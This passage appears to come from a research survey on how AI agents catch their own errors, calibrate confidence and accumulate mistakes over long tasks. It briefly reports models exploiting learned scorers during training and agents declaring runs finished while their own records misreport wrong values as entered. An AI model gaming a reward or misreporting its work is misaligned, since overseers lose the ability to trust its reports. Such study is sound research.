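Reasoning models show a similar gap between planted and natural errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On 55% to 78% of GSM8K questions, the thinking reached a wrong conclusion but the model still gave the right final answer. When the thinking went wrong without an inserted error, the final answer was right in only 7% to 11% of cases. They also found a direction in the activations linked to catching errors, and shifting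 activations along it helped models find mistakes in written solutions. But on ordinary maths tests, the shift changed accuracy by less than 4 points in 14 of 16 comparisons, so this method at least did not bring out much unused ability.

More capable models may still miss their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. If so, as agents become more capable, a larger share of the mistakes left in their work would be ones they cannot detect.

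### A spectral account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of why generating a token, one of the small pieces of text a model produces, would suppress the detection of an error in it. Let $h_t$ be the model's internal state at step $t$. The matrix $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ describes how a small disturbance in one state changes the next. Over $T$ steps, the combined effect is

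$$F_T = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. If $\rho$ is below 1, disturbances fade under repeated application of $F_T$, and if it is above 1, some of them grow. By the main theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. The proposed explanation is that an error the model generates disturbs the model's state, and the disturbance persists and makes later predictions consistent with the error. In this account, an error in the user's message arrives as fixed text, which the model can judge from an undisturbed state.

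The theorem assumes that the matrices $J_t$ are bounded, that each state equals the previous state plus a differentiable update, and that the largest eigenvalue of $F_T$ is not repeated. A fourth assumption, that each training update is limited in size, supports a separate result about reinforcement learning.

The argument has serious gaps. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the additive form in the second assumption applies from one layer to the next, not from one token to the next. The proof also contrasts fixed text with a disturbance of the model's state, but in Self-Correction Bench the experimenter inserted both errors as fixed text. Finally, the proof assumes that the model can detect an error whose effect fades, but fading could equally mean that the model's state no longer holds information about the error.

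The explanation of why "Wait" helps is no better. Petrova and Vejsiu conclude that a correction marker works if its relative strength exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, but their derivation gives the opposite inequality. They then fit the effect of "Wait" at $\rho = 0.95$, where there is no blind spot to remove according to their main theorem. They report that $\rho$ is above 1 in models with large blind spots and below 1 in models trained by reinforcement learning, which would be interesting even without a valid proof. But they give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models whose individual rates average about 36%. The training-data explanation has much better support.

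### Training a model to correct itself

If the blind spot is partly a habit learned from polished text, further training should be able to change it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Fine-tuning the model on examples of corrections helped little, for two reasons. Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so examples built on its old mistakes do not teach it to fix the new ones. The model can also do well in training by giving its best answer first and then changing nothing.

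Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. This stops the model from succeeding merely by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

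$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The reward increases by $\alpha$ when a revision corrects a wrong answer, decreases by $\alpha$ when it makes a right answer wrong, and gets no bonus when correctness doesn't change.

After this training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and the damage rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. By the break-even rule, revision now helps a model whose initial accuracy is below about 86%, up from 24%. On a programming test, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

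Training a model on its own fresh mistakes seems to matter. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on solutions with planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. On Sudoku puzzles, one model then recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. Lack of variety in the planted errors doesn't explain such failures, because in multiplication, where recognition also fell, they included exact copies of more than 95% of the natural errors. Even when a model flagged a mistake, it often repeated the same wrong step. Tsui also used planted errors to measure the 76.0% reduction from fine-tuning, so that result may not hold for errors a model makes itself.

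Practice at checking solutions may help models catch their own errors more than practice at producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models became much better at verifying their own solutions when trained explicitly to do so, but training them only to produce solutions improved their verification little.

### What reasoning models changed

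Reasoning models acquired some of this ability from a simpler reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers in the required format, checked by fixed rules. The model was not directly rewarded for reconsidering earlier text, but it began to do so during training, often with phrases like "wait" or "alternatively", according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did better when the error was in their own turn.

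Reasoning models rarely overturn an answer once they have reached one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five maths tests. More than 90% of the passages in which a model re-examined an answer only confirmed it, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Re-examination took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy. The correction rate is low partly because many first answers were already right, and it leaves out errors that a model fixed before reaching its first answer. Training other models on solutions with more re-examination raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

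SCoRe and R1-Zero both learned from programs that compared their answers with known ones or, for code, ran tests. Neither model needs those programs after training, so an agent may correct itself alone with a skill that it learned with help. Its success without supervision is not evidence that it could have learned the skill that way. The training tasks also came from maths, code and logic, where fixed rules can identify a right answer. R1-Zero's developers avoided using a learned model to score its reasoning because they had seen that models tend to exploit such scorers during large-scale training. The fine-tuned Llama model improved on maths errors after practising on other subjects, which suggests that the habit of correction can spread between subjects. These experiments do not test whether it extends to judging a source or a plan, where no simple program could have supplied the reward.

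## Calibration over a long task

An agent that misses some of its own errors could still be safe to leave alone if it knew how likely its work was to be right. It could stop, start again or ask for help when its work was likely to be wrong. But most agents that researchers have tested on long tasks are overconfident. Some can still tell their better runs from their worse ones, which is a separate ability from knowing how likely each run is to be right.

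### Measuring calibration

Let $c$ be an agent's stated confidence and let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. In symbols, the agent is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every confidence level $p$ that it uses. To measure this on real data, researchers sort forecasts into bins of similar confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of successes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

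$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of $(c - Y)^2$ over all forecasts. Lower is better for both measures. Here are five forecasts by an imaginary agent:

| Task | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| B | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| C | 90% | failure | 0.81 |
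| D | 60% | success | 0.16 |
| E | 60% | failure | 0.36 |

Two of the three 90% forecasts came true, which is 23.3 points below the stated confidence, and one of the two 60% forecasts did, which is 10 points below. The ECE is therefore $\frac{3}{5}(0.233) + \frac{2}{5}(0.10) = 0.18$. The squared errors add up to 1.35 over five forecasts, so the Brier score is 0.27.

An agent that said 60% every time would have an ECE of 0, because three of the five tasks succeeded, and a Brier score of 0.24. It would do better on both measures than the agent in the table, but its forecasts would be useless for deciding which task a person should check. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give likely successes more confidence than likely failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting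 as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The agent in the table scores 0.58, and the one that always says 60% scores 0.5.

An agent can also rank perfectly and be badly calibrated, for instance by giving 99% to every success and 98% to every failure. Anyone with a record of outcomes can fix this through recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed at that probability. Recalibration cannot help much if the agent ranks badly, because the new numbers are no more informative than the old ones.

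### From single steps to a whole task

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration separately for an agent's individual steps and for its whole run. Step-level calibration means that, for example, 95% of the steps given 95% confidence achieve their immediate purpose. Trajectory-level calibration means that, at every point in the run, 70% of the runs given 70% confidence at that point eventually succeed. If calibration were only averaged over the run, underconfidence early on could cancel out overconfidence later.

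Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent is right to be 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

An agent can be perfectly calibrated about every step and still fail nearly two tasks in three. But multiplying the steps' success probabilities often gives the wrong probability that an agent will complete the whole task.

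One reason is that agents can recover from errors. If the agent repairs four out of five failed steps before they do any harm, each step ruins the task only 1% of the time, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises to $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. But recovery takes steps, which may be limited. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. After its first error, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60% of runs, but only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, because undoing the damage had used up too many steps.

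Errors can also be correlated. Imagine that the agent misunderstands 5% of tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but gets every step of the others right. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. Now imagine that exactly one step fails in every run, each of the 20 being equally likely. Each step again succeeds 95% of the time, but no run ever succeeds. Step confidences of 95% are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 95%. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the exact formula is

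$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Here $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Multiplying the $p_i$ is correct only when $\rho = 0$. If no error is recoverable, the task's chance of success is always the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. But an agent in the middle of a run doesn't know whether all its earlier steps succeeded.

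In ALFWorld, a planning program can tell exactly whether a step took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of Qwen's first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of no such error, while the measured figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, it was 14% against 27%. The errors were clustered, partly because some games are harder than others, so multiplication was too pessimistic. (Whether early mistakes also cause later ones is a separate question.)

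Multiplying an agent's own stated confidences more often overestimates than underestimates its chance of completing the whole task correctly, because it compounds any overconfidence at each step. When Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 on single questions to 0.36–0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about the steps had roughly ten times the effect of the correlation.

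### How confidence changes during a run

Agents can instead directly forecast whether the whole task will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult repairs to real software. At several points during each repair, a separate copy of the same model read the work and estimated its chance of success. This copy could read files but not run tests.

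| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After the finished repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline brought the average closer to the actual success rate without showing which repairs were bad. Estimates jumped again once there was a complete repair to look at. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking result distracts the model from how hard the task was. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, because it might not find the exact name of a setting. The estimate was 82% after it saw a finished repair, but the repair failed.

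Other agents have become more overconfident as they worked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every action on an easier set of software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o grew substantially less so. In ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten. This is fairly clearly because successful runs finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are about to fail, and Qwen does not lower its confidence enough to reflect that. The number of steps taken so far separated successful runs from failed ones much better than Qwen's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, which means it tended to be higher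 in the runs that failed.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older open model answer the same 300 questions by searching, and each model took about three steps per question on average. Gemini succeeded on 72% and the older model on 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was 0.25, twice the older model's.

### Halfway and at the end

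The most detailed study of timing is *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters answered 646 hard research questions, eight times each, by searching the web and reading pages. Each run could use up to 80 tool calls, and the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. To compare runs of different lengths, Li and colleagues selected those with at least 11 steps and examined them at every tenth of their length.

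Halfway through the task, the agents' mean confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.34. Both errors equal the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, to within rounding. This can happen only if the agents were overconfident in practically every confidence bin, so the overconfidence wasn't limited to a few extreme runs.

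Discrimination improved much more. Mean AUROC for stated confidence was 0.60 halfway through the run, still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through, and 0.85 at the end. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was right and 6 points lower when it was wrong. An agent's final confidence of 65% should not be read as a 65% chance of being right, but it is a much better sign that the answer is right than a final confidence of 40%.

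Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. On BrowseComp, the question set with the longest runs, they detected at least one switch in 87% of runs and an average of 8.5 per run. Halfway through a run, an agent is often confident in a lead it will soon abandon. On command-line tasks, where switches were rarer, AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. This fits the explanation, but a command-line agent also gets feedback when its programs fail, which could itself make its confidence more informative.

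An agent's confidence scores can be useful if they rank its answers well, even when the numbers themselves are wrong. Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One agent finished its run and started again if its final confidence was below 90%, while the other paused to reflect whenever its confidence dropped below 80%. The agent that restarted got more answers right in a similar number of steps, with no outside check on its answers. But an agent has to finish a run before it can restart this way, so the method is less useful for a project that runs for days and whose early results other work already relies on.

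### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to provide the missing early warning through training. Earlier methods had mostly rewarded a model for judging its current answer or step. Hathidara's target at each step $t$ was the chance that the current run would eventually succeed, given everything that had happened in it so far, $h_t$:

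$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

The agent attempted each task six times, and the outcome of each attempt served as the label for all its steps. The basic calibration reward was $1 - (c_t - Y)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c_t - p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c_t = p$, so the agent does best by giving an accurate probability. The four versions tested live on ALFWorld also included small terms to control how spread out the forecasts were, and two gave successes and failures equal weight.

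An agent's confidence can rank runs correctly even if the agent can't tell how its current attempt is going, because some tasks are easier than others and a run that has lasted a long time is more likely to be failing. Hathidara controlled for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and for run length by comparing them at the same step number. He also looked separately at the first three steps, where the step number alone predicts nothing.

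On ALFWorld, the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs have more steps. Stating 5.7% confidence at every step would have brought the error close to zero.

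The results for the first three steps are better evidence of discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% came from successful runs, up from 49%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

This gain came mainly from the agent learning to recognise the kinds of task it fails at. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, no version was significantly better than the untrained agent. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved these same-task comparisons by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the effect disappeared over the whole run. There is little evidence that the agent learned to notice when a task it can normally manage is going wrong, which would be more useful in a long unsupervised run.

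### Why rewarding right answers breeds overconfidence

Training may partly explain why models are overconfident. Developers improve reasoning with reinforcement learning on maths and code problems whose answers a program can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. Its accuracy rose, but so did the average probability it gave its own answers, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error, counted only over groups of answers where the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy, increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

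The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward on any question is the total probability the model assigns to right responses. It is highest when all the probability is on right responses, whether one or several. Ma and colleagues overstate this when they say that every optimal solution puts all the probability on a single response. But the reward doesn't discourage such concentration or encourage the model to express doubt. The model can then carry near-certainty learned on the training problems over to new problems where its favoured answer is wrong.

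Ma and colleagues show that adding a reward for calibration, the obvious remedy, can conflict with the reward for correct responses. Suppose a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its correct responses. Changing its weights to make correct responses more likely then also raises its confidence, and changing them to lower its confidence makes correct responses less likely. In their tests on problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, an earlier method that added a Brier term to the reward cut calibration error from 0.52 to 0.22 but also lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%.

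The paper's own method, DCPO, trains reasoning and confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for a right answer changes only how the model reasons and answers, and the reward for calibration changes only how it states its confidence. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's eight attempts at the question were right. On the same AIME problems, accuracy was 41.6% and calibration error was 0.19. Averaged over five maths tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to bring overconfidence, at least on maths and code questions with a single final answer. But DCPO needs the correct answers to compute both rewards.

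### Calibration without outcomes

Recalibration also requires outcomes, because a model needs an outside source to know how often it is right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, notes that calibration differs in this way from the other kinds of consistency it considers. A model can check by itself whether two of its answers agree.

The outcomes needed to correct an agent's confidence can come from earlier runs. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to agents' past runs, using 48 features of the probabilities the agents had assigned to their own words. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model's calibration error was 0.03, against 0.66 for the agents' stated confidence. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, was only 0.64 against 0.61, so the correction mostly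 consisted of learning how rarely the agents succeeded. It also worked on some new kinds of task without refitting. An agent could use such a correction in an unsupervised run, but its confidence could again be badly wrong if the new tasks were much harder than the old ones.

Not all models make good use of outcomes when they get them. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in sequence. For each job it accepted, a model gained one dollar if it succeeded and lost one dollar if it failed. Half the jobs were within each model's ability, and the results of accepted jobs stayed in its context. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs and earned more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and every model still overestimated its chances of success after eight jobs.

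An agent that sees no outcomes can still answer a question several times and check whether its answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train confidence on this agreement without labels, and reports that agreement predicts correctness well in reasoning models. Majority-vote reward instead uses agreement to reward the answers themselves. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, the best measures of agreement across eight runs ranked answers nearly as well as final stated confidence, and on Humanity's Last Exam they did better.

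Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. For such cases, *BaseCal* (2026) proposes using the base model as the reference instead. This is the same model before developers trained it to follow instructions, and it was better calibrated than the finished model in all three model families tested. This method needs no labels either, but the base model may share many of the finished model's false beliefs.

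Asking models from different companies isn't a reliable solution. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether software repairs would succeed. Before work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models instead reviewed finished repairs with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

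An agent can also make itself more cautious. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), agents with no extra training wrote down their confidence and doubts at each step, and both stayed in the context. On ALFWorld, the calibration error of their final confidence was 0.11, compared with 0.31 for ordinary agents. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.26 to 0.22.

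It is hard to know how much caution to add. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-5.2 Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 to 12 points for both good and bad repairs. This cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while recalibration against known outcomes cut it to 0.01. Greater caution helped because the model had been overconfident, which the researchers knew from its results. Claude Opus 4.5 was already underconfident three quarters of the way through its runs, so lowering its estimates at that point would have made its calibration worse.

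An agent can still check whether its beliefs are consistent. If it gives a project a 95% chance of success and a necessary step only 80%, at least one estimate must be wrong, and the agent can discover that without seeing any outcome. But consistent estimates can all be too high. In the coding-job experiment, the models' choices to accept or decline jobs were close to optimal given their own estimates, but they earned less than they could have because those estimates were too high.

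Suppose an agent is converting a year of foreign invoices using an out-of-date exchange rate from its notes. Its totals add up, repeated runs give the same answer, and it has recorded no doubts. Everything the agent can inspect would look the same if the rate were correct, so it will be equally confident in the totals either way. It could use past outcomes to estimate how often rates in its notes are out of date and adjust its confidence to match, but it would still have to look up this rate to find out whether it is correct.

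## How early mistakes raise the rate of later ones

An out-of-date exchange rate in an agent's notes makes every later total that uses it wrong, even if the agent's arithmetic is correct. A mistake in the context can also make an agent more likely to make new mistakes, which researchers call self-conditioning. If this effect is strong, errors build up faster than they would at a constant rate.

### Compounding at a constant error rate

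Let $p$ be the chance that an agent gets a step right. If this chance is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing $t$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t.$$

The agent succeeds half the time when $p^t = 0.5$. Taking logarithms gives the length at which this happens:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is 69 steps, and for $p = 0.999$ it is 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

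The formula overestimates success if accuracy falls during a run. It also underestimates success if the agent can repair its mistakes or if some tasks are easier than others, as in ALFWorld. Differences in difficulty can have a large effect. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. Using the average of 99%, the formula predicts that 13% of 200-step tasks succeed. The true figure is 42%, and nearly all of those successes come from the easier half.

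### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail on long tasks even when the tasks require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, then reply with only the new total.

The seven models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to include a mistake. The models could easily look up numbers or add two numbers, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of a total.

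Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Inherited errors do not explain the fall, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. To separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of the mistakes in it, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which must be due to length. It dropped further as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

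Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in that history rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. If so, we wouldn't expect size alone to help, because larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

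*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports the same two effects in a different task. Models had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, so no correct answer depended on an earlier one. When the researchers corrupted letters a model had already written, its next letter was more often wrong. Correcting wrong letters helped less than corrupting right ones hurt. Length also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that decline came within the first 67 letters.

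In ordinary runs across the six tasks, accuracy was only about 50% once 15% of the earlier items were wrong. This figure overstates how much early mistakes cause later ones, because hard problems produce errors both early and late. Items were also scored by position, so skipping one could make every later item count as wrong.

Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run and can't explain why Qwen3 32B made its first mistake so early. It matters in tasks that can tolerate a few mistakes, because it raises the chance that the agent will make too many.

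### What reasoning changes

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The words to be added were still in the context, so a model could in principle recompute the total from them. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

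Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning reached no more than six. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps, and Claude's to about one in 1,900.

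Reasoning seems to help because the model works out the current situation. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3 8B violated its task's constraints in 49% of attempts without its own reasoning and in 6% with it. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect, and an accurate table of the current state cut the rate only to 32%.

But mistakes in their context can still affect reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before solving the problem themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 moderately hard problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each.

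| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. On a number puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after rejecting a draft reduced the harm from wrong drafts, but the model then made less use of correct ones.

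The two experiments probably got different results because they put different things in the context. In the running-sum task, the earlier errors were in turns that were already over. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the context held other models' drafts of an answer to the same problem, so it made sense for the model to build on them. An agent on a long job will have both kinds of material in its context, and a failed attempt to fix a bug it is still working on is more like the drafts.

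### Shortening the history and other remedies

The first of three remedies Sinha and colleagues tried was telling models to check their previous total before each new step. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks soon filled the context and accuracy collapsed. Reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. This fits the self-correction blind spot, though even a model that looked for errors could get the check itself wrong.

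Next, they had a model answer each turn several times and took a majority vote. This helped only a little, because voting removes random slips but all the copies read the same flawed history. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had more success with votes among copies that each saw only one small calculation. Their agent computed MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. When ordinary programs did the arithmetic, 21 of the 34 finished runs from one provider were correct. Another 71 runs never produced a result, though some of these were abandoned tests. When a second model did the arithmetic instead, voting corrected many of its slips, and most remaining failures came from the main model carrying a number forward wrongly.

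The third remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, worked much better, and the fewer turns the model could see, the longer it kept going. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But an agent that forgets which repairs it has tried may try them again. Pai and Xian's model failed early when they removed its previous reasoning, so the same kind of cut can help on one task and hurt on another. *LEAD* (2026) reports that splitting a task into isolated steps helps more than shortening the context alone. Its method keeps some nearby steps visible so that the model can correct errors.

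Cleaning up the history can also hide damage that still needs repair. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. A second model then took over. When the researchers rewrote the history to say that the first agent had entered the right value, while the wrong one was still in the plan, the second model got 44% of the next entries right, down from 50% with the original history. A note that admitted the mistake and gave the right value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Such false histories also arise without anyone editing them. Of 1,074 runs that agents had declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered. (A successor can inherit drift from the assigned goal in a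 similar way.)

### Which part of a long task fails

A single figure for accuracy per step can hide very different kinds of failure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B process 400 records one at a time, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to update a running count of the records processed, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

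The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its rate of processing errors stayed roughly steady, but it got worse at recognising duplicates. The chance of a first mistake rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The model missed repeats of codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, though it did not get worse at spotting recent repeats. It also wrongly flagged 39 new codes as repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first. The rise also appeared at steps where the history contained no errors, so self-conditioning is not the whole explanation, although this check rests on only five late errors.

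Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model was adding one correctly each time, so the error caused no new ones, and all of these later steps would have been right by the running-sum experiment's scoring. When a program stated the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

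Irrelevant text before each record also made the counter fail in all 20 runs. A list of the codes already seen did the same, though it reduced mistakes about duplicates. In a shorter test with the irrelevant text, repeating the true count before every message prevented all counting errors. A single reminder after the first error kept the count correct for the rest of the run in only 4 of 15 cases. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count, so they were an external signal.

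These results come from one small model on an artificial task. They still matter because an error rate can rise for reasons other than earlier errors, and an early error can do lasting damage even if the error rate stays constant. An agent's designer would also have to check that a fix for one part of the work doesn't break another.

### Errors in realistic work

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a person. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis of METR's data suggested that the failure rate falls as a task continues.

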